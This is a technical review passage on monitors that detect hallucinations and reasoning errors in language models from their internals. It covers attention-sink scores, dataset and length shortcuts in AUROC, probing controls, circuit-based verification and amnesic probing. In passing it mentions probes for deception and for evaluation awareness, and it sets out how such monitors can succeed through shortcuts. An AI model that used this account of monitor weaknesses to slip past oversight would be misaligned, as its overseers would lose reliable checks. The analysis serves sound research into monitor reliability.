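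That conclusion is too strong. The monitor receives only attention weights, so it can't select sinks by their value vectors, and a match between layers is only a correlation. The length of the attention output also depends on the value vectors of all the tokens in the sum, so it doesn't isolate the sink's contribution. The researchers say the leading sink, usually the start marker, already provides a strong signal. If its value vector is short, that signal probably doesn't come from the information the sink adds, but it might come from the attention the sink takes from other tokens.

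They also tried to find out which heads matter. For this they refitted the logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which forces many coefficients to zero by minimising

$$\sum_j |\beta_j| + C\sum_n \text{loss}_n$$

The first sum runs over features and the second over responses. With $C$ set to 0.75, the monitor kept at most 4% of its features:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B: responses | Features kept (of 6,720) | Mistral-Nemo: responses | Features kept (of 12,800) |
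|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 763 | 58 | 813 | 110 |
| GSM8K | 1,302 | 38 | 1,211 | 82 |
| NQ-Open | 2,722 | 204 | 3,603 | 510 |
| UMWP | 5,195 | 228 | 5,194 | 177 |

The researchers describe this as a "relatively localized internal signature". But the loss is a sum over responses, so with a fixed $C$ the penalty has less influence on a larger dataset. In both models, monitors trained on the two larger datasets kept more features than those trained on the two smaller ones, so the number of features kept depends partly on dataset size. Because heads are correlated, a dropped head may also carry much the same signal as one the monitor kept.

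As an alternative, they kept the features whose mean absolute SHAP value was above a chosen quantile. SHAP spread importance over more features, but its highest-ranked features largely overlapped with those the L1 penalty selected. The overlap, which they present as corroboration, is weak support because a feature with a large coefficient in a logistic regression will often get large SHAP values too. The comparison of how many features each method selects also depends on which quantile the researcher chooses.

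These rankings don't test the proposed explanation, which holds only if stronger sinks push the monitor towards "hallucination". The researchers add up the absolute coefficients in each layer, which hides their direction. They also use these layer scores to suggest that increased mixing of information between tokens may drive the signal. But their main explanation describes a shift away from broad mixing, and they cite a claim that sinks prevent excessive mixing. The layer scores are compatible with both ideas because they show only where the monitor's coefficients are large.

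The researchers call sink scores "a correlational signal" and say that the scores alone don't show that sinks cause hallucinations. They propose testing for causation by manipulating the sinks, for example by removing attention heads, and checking whether hallucinations become rarer.

### Why finding a common signal is still progress

A defender of SinkProbe could reply, with good reason, that science often advances by showing that several results have one source. If the four successful monitors, described in terms of grounding, bottlenecks, copying and self-attention, all respond to how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens, there is less to explain, and their success doesn't count as four independent confirmations. A proposed cause also has to fit more evidence, including the TriviaQA results, where the model had no document to ignore.

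The evidence that these features measure a single signal is incomplete. On UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, the self-attention feature had an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.757 for SinkProbe, so self-attention probably carries some information that the largest sink scores miss. Researchers could measure how much by training one monitor on all five features and comparing it with the best single-feature monitor. They could also compare responses with equally strong sinks but different lookback ratios. If the ratio still separated correct from wrong answers, sink strength alone would not explain why the ratio works.

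*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) unifies the features differently. Its monitor, CHARM, is a neural network that treats tokens as points and attention weights as links between them. The authors prove that CHARM can approximate both the lookback ratio and LLM-Check's score as closely as desired, provided that texts have a maximum length and attention weights stay above some fixed positive value. This is useful for detection because a single monitor can learn either feature or something better. But two features aren't necessarily related just because a flexible network can compute both. The Laplacian identity is more informative about whether features are related, because it specifies exactly how the eigenvalue changes with the sink score.

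Testing whether sinks contribute to errors requires intervening on them. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removed them from an image generator, and a standard measure of how well the images matched their prompts changed by no more than about 0.002. Image generators work differently from language models, so sinks could still matter for hallucinations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a token that receives a lot of attention has a large effect on the output.

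## Is the monitor reading the model's error or the dataset?

A feature can have a clear definition, a high rank and a stable attribution but indicate only which dataset or task a response came from. Researchers often train a monitor on several datasets or tasks together, and errors are usually more common in some than in others. A monitor can then perform well by identifying the source of a response and predicting a higher chance of error for sources where errors are common.

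Suppose a researcher pools 1,000 restaurant descriptions, 90% of which contain a hallucination, with 1,000 news summaries, 10% of which do. Every description contains numerals and no summary does. A monitor that only checks for numerals has an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled data and 0.50 within each dataset. SHAP correctly attributes the monitor's output entirely to the numeral feature, because the monitor uses nothing else. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the language model has trouble with numbers.

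The pooled AUROC hides the problem because it compares every faulty response with every good one, wherever they came from:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} p_j\,q_k\,A_{jk}$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of faulty responses that come from dataset $j$, $q_k$ is the share of good responses that come from dataset $k$, and $A_{jk}$ is the probability that a faulty response from $j$ scores above a good one from $k$. Only the terms with $j = k$ compare responses from the same dataset, and in this example they cover 18% of the pairs.

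Different prompts can change a monitor's measured performance, just as different datasets can. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the AUROC of one monitoring score for a Qwen model rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the deception tests also included responses to prompts that asked for false statements.

### BEACON: seven datasets in one pool

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali et al., 2026) pools seven question-answering datasets, has Mistral-7B produce about 30 outputs per question, and computes 31 features from those outputs. Some features measure how much the answers disagree in meaning, and others use the model's token probabilities. The paper labels an answer a hallucination if its embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, has a cosine similarity of 0.85 or less with that of a reference answer.

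The monitor, a set of boosted trees, had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the pooled data. The researchers also trained and tested it on each dataset separately:

| Dataset | Responses | Hallucination rate | AUROC within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 40.5% | 0.75 |
| PopQA | 800 | 72.0% | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 29.7% | 0.65 |
| MuSiQue | 800 | 85.0% | 0.65 |
| Natural Questions | 800 | 81.0% | 0.58 |
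| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,000 | 84.5% | 0.56 |
| BoolQ | 800 | 27.0% | 0.54 |

These rows add up to 6,017 responses, but the paper's total is 7,617, so any calculation from them is approximate. By these numbers, only about 11% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compare two responses from the same dataset. Scoring each response only by its dataset's hallucination rate would give an AUROC of about 0.78. Also ordering the responses within each dataset as accurately as BEACON does would raise that to 0.79.

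Dataset identity could therefore explain most of the pooled result, if the features reveal it. Bera and colleagues made the datasets harder to tell apart by normalising each feature separately within each dataset, which removes differences in average and spread but not all differences. One feature is the entropy of five answers grouped by meaning, which has at most seven values because five answers can form groups in only seven ways. If all five answers agree, the entropy is 0. Normalisation turns that 0 into −1.0 in a dataset with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and into −1.5 in one with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A decision tree can split between these two numbers and so tell the datasets apart, but it is unknown whether BEACON's trees do this.

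The other possible explanation for the drop is smaller training sets. The pooled monitor learned from about 5,300 responses, while each within-dataset monitor had only 640 to 800. This probably explains some of the drop but not all of it, because one feature does well on the pooled data without any training. Cluster entropy, another measure of disagreement between answers, has a pooled AUROC of 0.72 when low values are treated as a sign of hallucination, which is higher than the full monitor's AUROC within six of the seven datasets. If cluster entropy worked equally well within datasets, 640 examples should have been enough for the monitor to learn to use it. Differences between datasets therefore probably account for much of its pooled score.

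Two more tests would help settle the question. The first would measure how well the pooled monitor ranks responses within each dataset. The second would train a monitor on 640 responses drawn from the whole pool. If that monitor's pooled AUROC stayed near 0.8, training set size would not explain the gap.

### What BEACON's feature ranking can support

Bera and colleagues ranked the features by XGBoost's gain importance, not by SHAP. The highest-ranked feature that needs access to the model's token probabilities came 12th, and they concluded that a monitor without such access "loses minimal information".

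The ranking doesn't support this, because the importance of these features is spread over many columns. The top 15 features have 65.7% of the importance. XGBoost normally scales importances to add up to 100%, so the other 16 share the remaining 34.3%, about 2.1% each. Sixteen of the 31 features need access to the model, so together they have roughly a third of the total, slightly more than the top three features combined.

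A test with fewer features is better evidence. Four features computed from text alone reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.789 for all 31 features in the same test. Token probabilities therefore add little to the pooled score. But if that score mostly reflects differences between datasets, token probabilities could still help find errors within a single dataset.

The researchers also conclude that no single signal is enough. They report AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.60 for single features and attribute the gap between 0.60 and BEACON's 0.81 to combining signals. But the top-ranked feature, cluster entropy, is the one with an AUROC of 0.28, and an AUROC far below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it. Reversing the feature's sign gives the 0.72 mentioned above, which shrinks the gap from 0.22 to 0.09. Choosing the sign requires labelled data, as does training BEACON. Combining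 features still helps on the pooled data, though part of the gain may come from recognising datasets more reliably.

The reversed sign is a warning, because high cluster entropy means that the model gave answers with different meanings, which should be a sign of error. Bera and colleagues note that Mistral-7B invents answers to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions without showing any uncertainty. If high-error datasets tend to have low entropy, pooling the datasets can reverse the direction found within each one.

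### The three tasks in RAGTruth

RAGTruth, the source of most of TPA's labels, contains three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data (data-to-text). *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

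A simple classifier labels every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response correct. The table compares its AUROC for Llama-2-7B with those of detectors that use the model's internals.

| Detector | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
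| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

ReDeEP performs worse than chance on data-to-text, yet its overall score is slightly better than that of the task-only classifier. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON data, and a logistic regression on the last layer's activations recognised them with an AUROC of 1.0. The information needed for the shortcut is therefore easy to find in the model's internals. The drop in performance within tasks suggests that these detectors benefit from that information, although its presence alone doesn't prove that a given detector uses it.

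Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another set of questions about supplied passages. AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Training on one RAGTruth task and testing on another mostly gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.60. This cross-task test is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers used the layers and settings that had worked best on all tasks together. With those settings, logistic regression reached only 0.56 to 0.60 even on the task it was trained on, so it had learned little that could transfer.

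TPA's part-of-speech features might also reveal the task. Data-to-text prompts include addresses and star ratings, so the responses may contain more numerals than responses to the other tasks. A non-zero LN_NUM would then partly indicate that a response is a business description. This hypothesis is untested, and it would not by itself explain why LN_NUM points in opposite directions for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, because data-to-text has the highest hallucination rate for both. The task also cannot explain all of TPA's performance. Llama2-13B's hallucination rates for the three tasks are 95%, 40% and 31%. With equal numbers of responses per task, ranking responses by their task's rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.79, and TPA reached 0.87. Computing TPA's AUROC and SHAP values separately for each task would show how much of its ranking depends on the task.

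### Answer length and the labels

A monitor can use response length as a shortcut even within a single task. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, 10% of two-sentence responses and 40% of ten-sentence responses contain one. Length then predicts the label even though the model is equally reliable in every sentence. Internal features can also reflect length. Attention entropy, for instance, can reach 4.6 over 100 tokens and 5.3 over 200.

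*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how well answer length predicts errors on three question-answering datasets. The average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.71 for Mistral-7B. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers, scored 0.75 and 0.69. Its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be measuring length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other variable raised it to only 0.858.

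The labelling method can make length look even more informative. Many researchers label an answer by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count scores below 0.3 as hallucinations. If the reference is the single word "Moscow", a response of $n$ words that includes it scores

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

The five-word answer "He was born in Moscow" scores 0.33 and passes, while the seven-word answer "Peter the Great was born in Moscow" scores 0.25 and counts as a hallucination. A monitor trained on such labels learns to flag long answers, and SHAP will give high ranks to features that vary with length.

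In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's AUROC for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions was 0.87 with ROUGE labels and 0.67 when another language model judged the answers. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding content, AUROC with ROUGE labels on the same dataset rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions.

### Benchmarks with ready-made answers

Some benchmarks supply both the correct and the hallucinated answers, so a detector may learn how their wording differs. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on 11 other models. Four of the datasets use ready-made answers, while models wrote the answers freely in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench.

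DRIFT is a classifier trained on changes in hidden states between a language model's upper layers. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, one of the datasets with ready-made answers. A control from the same paper, which measured the similarity between answers' wording without using the model's internals, scored 0.98 there. When freely generated answers replaced the ready-made ones, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

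That drop is better evidence than the wording control. The control's formula includes the reference answer, which a monitor wouldn't normally have, so the control's high score doesn't show that a monitor could use the same clue. A classifier trained only on the response text would be a fairer control.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only DRIFT and SAPLMA were consistently above chance outside the contaminated tests. On HaluBench, both reached an AUROC of about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT averaged 0.67 and SAPLMA 0.71. Both are supervised probes on raw hidden states, so their success doesn't support any ranking of named features. It is also unclear to what extent HaluBench contains wording clues, because the control's AUROC there is 0.77 in the paper's main table but about 0.50 in a figure.

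The results for RAGTruth have a similar inconsistency. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table includes one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The researchers also used only 500 RAGTruth responses, 400 of them for training. The scores may be poor only because 400 training examples are too few.

### A single direction, but a different one in each dataset

If errors always changed the hidden states in the same way, a monitor trained on one dataset should work on others. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a simple pattern within datasets but not between them. They gave three models factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets and calculated the difference between the average hidden states:

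$$\delta = \mu_{\text{hallucinated}} - \mu_{\text{factual}}$$

Scoring responses by their position along this one direction gave an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a logistic regression on the full hidden state. Removing the direction lowered AUROC to 0.50, which the paper presents as evidence that the mean shift is necessary for detection. But this result is almost guaranteed for a linear probe, because without $\delta$ the two groups have the same average hidden state and the probe has almost nothing to use. The rise from 0.83 to 0.95 shows that the other dimensions matter too. They can help by cancelling noise, as suppressor variables do.

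Lee and colleagues tested for some shortcuts. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, and removing its effect changed the probe's score by no more than 0.003. Random labels gave an AUROC of 0.50. However, the directions for different datasets had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, had a similarity of 0.85.

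Lee and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. But both halves of TruthfulQA also share its style and format, so a dataset artefact would produce the same contrast. In a small test on answers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated itself, the direction derived from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance. The researchers therefore restrict their conclusions to paired, ready-made answers.

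### Detectors that do transfer

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) provide the best counter-evidence in *Grounding Probes*. They fed finished RAGTruth responses to a separate model and trained a logistic regression on its middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the response. With 15,090 training examples, the best version had an AUROC of 0.894 on the test set. Its average AUROC over the three tasks was 0.859, so most of its performance did not depend on knowing the task. These results also contradict the idea that such detectors cannot work on RAGTruth.

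Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 on the same data. When the researchers divided the responses into ten groups by length and compared only those within the same group, the probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881. They also trained the probe on responses from five of the six models and tested it on responses from the sixth. Even when none of the test prompts appeared in training, the AUROC changed by an average of only −0.003.

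The probe transferred unevenly to other datasets. On HaluEval, its four versions scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Length might contribute to the strong result on questions. On RAGTruth, length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.71 on questions but about 0.5 on the other two tasks. *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer. Rathmayr and colleagues controlled for length on RAGTruth, and the same control on HaluEval would test this explanation.

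Some named features also transfer, including the measure of attention spread that Ostmeier and colleagues tested on unseen datasets. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol and found that their effectiveness depended on both the task and the language model. So some of these detectors do more than recognise datasets, but a researcher has to check each one.

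### Controls for dataset shortcuts

The simplest control is to report AUROC within each dataset and task. For SHAP, the background rows should come from the same task as the response. In the restaurant example, this reduces the numeral feature's attribution to zero, because every restaurant description has the same value for that feature. To learn which features detect errors within a task, a researcher can train a separate monitor for that task, with enough data to make the comparison fair.

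Matched pairs compare a faulty answer with a good one for the same question and source, but they don't automatically control for other differences, such as length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes a financial dataset of 15,443 such pairs, where hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The researcher therefore has to match length as well, or compare answers within narrow length ranges. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) takes the second approach, and its detector's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length groups. The AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of responses, but that group contained only 31 responses.

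Another option is to test whether the feature itself is related to answer length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured the correlation between answer length and the model's confidence in its first token, then controlled for correctness. On PopQA, the correlation almost disappeared. On TriviaQA, it remained at about −0.18 for two of the three models.

A common check is to shuffle all the labels and retrain, after which the AUROC should fall to 0.5. This can reveal leaks between the training and test data, but not shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the label. Even a monitor that relied entirely on length would pass. Shuffling the labels only within each dataset is more informative, because it keeps each dataset's hallucination rate but removes any other link between the features and the labels. If a monitor trained on these labels still had a pooled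 AUROC of 0.75, that score could come only from recognising datasets. Its SHAP ranking would also show which features it uses to recognise them, and a researcher could compare that ranking with the one from the real labels.

The hardest test is to hold out a whole task, for example by training the monitor on two of RAGTruth's tasks and testing it on the third. If the monitor fails, it may have learned a shortcut, or the signs of error may differ between tasks. Success is more informative, but only if the tasks don't share a shortcut such as length, so the researcher should also test a length-only classifier on the held-out task.

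## What evidence can turn an attribution into a claim about mechanism?

If a feature ranks high in every retrained monitor and separates faulty from good responses within each task, its association with faulty responses is dependable, but a causal claim still needs an intervention on the target model. Few studies of monitors include one. An exception is the work on Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which researchers at Meta released in October 2025. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) start from a monitor's feature importances and then edit the language model in the middle of a calculation.

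### Turning a reasoning step into a graph

CRV looks for incorrect steps in the written-out reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Zhao and colleagues first replace each of the model's feed-forward networks with a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe this as a wider network that approximates the original but has few units active at a time:

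$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the feed-forward network, and $\hat m$ approximates the network's output. Each of CRV's transcoders has 131,072 units, and TopK sets all but the 128 largest activations to zero. Many units respond to something a person can name, such as multiplication. The literature calls these units features, but "units" avoids confusion with the columns of a monitor's table, which are also called features.

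The next step is to draw an attribution graph, whose points are the input tokens, the active units and the likely next tokens. An arrow from unit $s$ to unit $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A unit with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. If two other arrows contribute 0.4 and −0.1, the receiving unit's total input is 0.9.

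*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) makes these sums exact by freezing the attention weights at their values for the prompt. The graph therefore shows what attention carried from one token to another, but not why the model attended there. This is a serious gap for explaining a feature such as attention entropy.

CRV prunes each graph to the parts with the most influence on the output and computes three families of features:

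- Global statistics include the number of active units and the probability and entropy of the next-token prediction.
- Node statistics include the mean and maximum activation of the units, their influence on the output, and a count of active units in each layer.
- Topological statistics include the density of arrows, the presence of hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

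The monitor is a gradient-boosted tree classifier trained on these numbers.

### How well CRV finds errors

The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows AUROC for each combination of training and test data, along with the best competing method.

| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
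| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best competing method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

CRV outperforms every competing method when trained and tested on the same task. The size of its lead is harder to judge, because the probes on raw hidden states scored only 0.53 to 0.56, far below what such probes have achieved elsewhere. Errors are also rare, with only 0.2% of Boolean steps wrong, which leaves about 50 errors in the test set. On arithmetic, where 1.2% of steps are wrong, a threshold that catches 95% of errors also flags 37% of correct steps, so only about 3% of flagged steps contain an error.

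Transfer between tasks is weak, and two of the scores are below chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different kinds of reasoning produce distinct computational patterns. That may be right, but word problems and short expressions probably produce graphs of different sizes even when every step is correct, so a threshold learned on one task could be wrong for another.

The timing of the measurement also matters. CRV draws the graph at the last token of the finished step. When the researchers used the token just before the step instead, AUROC fell to 0.687 on Boolean steps and 0.860 on arithmetic, and stayed at about 0.70 on GSM8K. They suggest that the signs of a flawed computation are clearest once the model has carried it out. But by then the mistake is part of the text the model is processing, so some of the signal could be a reaction to the error. The 0.860 on arithmetic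 is better evidence that something was different before the step was written.

### Why small drops point to overlap

Zhao and colleagues also removed one family of features at a time and retrained the arithmetic monitor:

| Family removed | AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | – |
| Global | 0.896 | 0.029 |
| Node | 0.883 | 0.042 |
| Topological | 0.909 | 0.016 |

The paper describes a "clear hierarchy", with node statistics the most critical and topological ones the least. But the performance drops from removing each of the three families add up to 0.086, while the full monitor scores 0.425 above chance. Removing any one family leaves most of the performance intact, so the families must share much of their information. Some of this overlap follows from the definitions. For example, the total number of active units, a global feature, is the sum of the active units in each layer.

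In Shapley notation, each drop is $v(F) - v(F \setminus \{i\})$, the contribution of family $i$ when it is added last. It doesn't measure how well a monitor would perform using that family alone. If all three families were exact copies of one another, every drop would be zero, even though any one family would perform as well as all three together. The published ablation is compatible with topological statistics reaching 0.90 on their own, or only 0.60. Three families have only seven non-empty combinations, so the researchers could find out by training a monitor on each.

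### Two corrected calculations

In the intervention, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the feature importances pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced it to unit 91814 in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. They set that unit to zero and had the model write the step again. This time it added 14 and 7, multiplied the sum by 7 and reached the right answer, 147.

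In a second case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. Amplifying a multiplication unit led it to multiply −1 by 41 and get −41.

This is direct evidence about those units in those two calculations, because changing the units stopped the mistake in each. Zhao and colleagues go further, saying the interventions show that CRV's "structural signatures are causally implicated in errors". But the monitor's columns are summaries such as maximum activation and graph density. Nobody set the graph's density to a new value, and it isn't clear how one would. A person chose unit 91814 after following the graph back from a summary, so the experiment tests that choice more than the monitor's ranking.

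The unit's position also limits what the result can explain, because a last-layer unit acts almost directly on the next-token scores. The faulty step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so suppressing a unit that raises the score of "Multiply" may only have blocked the wrong word. The cause of the multiplication error could lie many layers earlier.

Both cases started from wrong answers, so they can't show whether the intervention would also spoil correct ones. There were only a few plausible operations, so disturbing the model in some other way might also have produced the right one. The researchers call the work a proof of concept. To go beyond that, they would need to report how many errors they tried to correct, how often intervening on other active units also worked, and how many correct steps the same change made wrong.

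The correction may also not carry over to the original Llama, because CRV analyses a version in which transcoders replace the feed-forward networks. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for a different model, with 18 layers, predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. They can make the outputs match exactly on a given prompt by adding back the transcoders' errors, but they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. Their perturbation experiments mostly agreed with the graphs. For CRV, a useful check would be to subtract the unit's contribution from the residual stream of the original Llama and see whether the calculation still comes out right.

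### The follow-up on code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to programs written by Gemma-2-2B, treating each line of code as a step. AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. Monitors trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 0.53 and 0.62, which shows weak transfer at best. The paper nevertheless calls this robust generalisation because it beats the model's own confidence, which scored 0.51 to 0.56.

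The overlap between correct and incorrect steps also differs between CRV and *CodeCircuit*. In CRV's plots, the incorrect steps form a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. In *CodeCircuit*, the correct steps form the cluster, although the paper describes the two results as consistent.

Their intervention set one middle-layer unit to zero, which changed the line "high = mid" to "high = mid - 1" and corrected a binary search that could loop forever. They say they also corrected code by amplifying units, but they illustrate only the binary search and show no comparison with other units. This is a second example of the kind of evidence CRV already had, and it doesn't justify their claim to have proved that the graph "captures the functional mechanism of generation".

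### Removing a feature and retraining the monitor

Four kinds of test can strengthen the case for a claim about mechanism. The one that takes the least effort is to retrain the monitor without some of its features and measure how much worse it performs, as CRV did with its families of features. This measures what the remaining features can't replace, whereas shuffling a column in a finished monitor measures how much that monitor relies on the column. If a monitor relies on one of two near-identical columns, shuffling that column ruins its predictions, but a monitor retrained without it can use the other and perform almost as well.

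*CrossHallu* (2026) used both on a hallucination detector with three groups of features, training every configuration with six seeds. When the language stayed the same, both methods pointed to the hidden-state features. When the detector had to work in a new language, shuffling any group made little difference because little of the detector's signal transferred.

If a monitor performs worse when retrained without a feature, that feature is useful for detection, but it could still be a suppressor. As in TPA's ablation, the target model never changes, so the result can't confirm or refute a claim about what causes that model's errors, whether or not the monitor's performance drops.

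### Control tasks

A probe can score well because it has learned a table of answers rather than because the hidden states encode the property in question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this on ELMo, a language model that predates today's systems. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one:

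| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. The control can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

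*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. The control task therefore needs to be chosen as carefully as the probe.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To control for this shortcut, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. The real probes had higher AUROCs than the control probes in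 all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

CRV could use the same design. Llama's final answers were right for 95% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 53% of those with ten, so anything in the graph that reveals an expression's length helps predict correctness. Zhao and colleagues report results separately by number of operators, and CRV still outperforms the baselines. Shuffling labels among steps at the same point in expressions of the same length would control for position as well as length.

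Weaker controls can look more reassuring than they are. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled all the labels for a three-way classification, and average accuracy over 13 models fell to 33%, as expected on new data if there is no leak. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) replaced its trained probe with random directions and found AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer. An average of 0.5 is guaranteed, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The narrow spread around 0.5 does show that most directions don't separate the classes. But the two classes came from different datasets, and this control doesn't show whether the trained probe detects evaluation or the dataset.

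Even a well-designed control task shows only that the hidden states contain information. The target model may never use it.

### Erasing information from the target model

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, uses grammatical information in its hidden states to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe used from the hidden states, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing, then ran BERT's word prediction on the altered states. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

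BERT normally predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered that to 62%, while removing information at random left it at 90%. Erasing information about where phrases begin made no difference, although a probe could identify those beginnings with 85% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate significantly with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a model can hold information that its later computation doesn't need.

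The random control can expose a weakness in the method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise erasure methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy after they erased fine-grained parts of speech.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
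|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so the older method removed nearly everything, and random removal did even more damage. The 14.6% figure is therefore no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The newer methods do provide evidence, because they removed little and still had a much larger effect than chance.

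Removing too little is also a mistake. Many researchers delete only the direction that a single probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a two-number example that the information can survive this. If the hidden state is $(y, y)$ and the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting it leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. Jiang found the same in small models trained to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one of them, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 with a new probe afterwards.

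Jiang reached different conclusions after deleting more directions. In a version of the pretrained model Pythia-160M fine-tuned on this task, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on average. Deleting up to 256 directions found by successive probes removed 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for random directions. Even this usually left some of the probed information in place, so the model could depend on it more than these results show.

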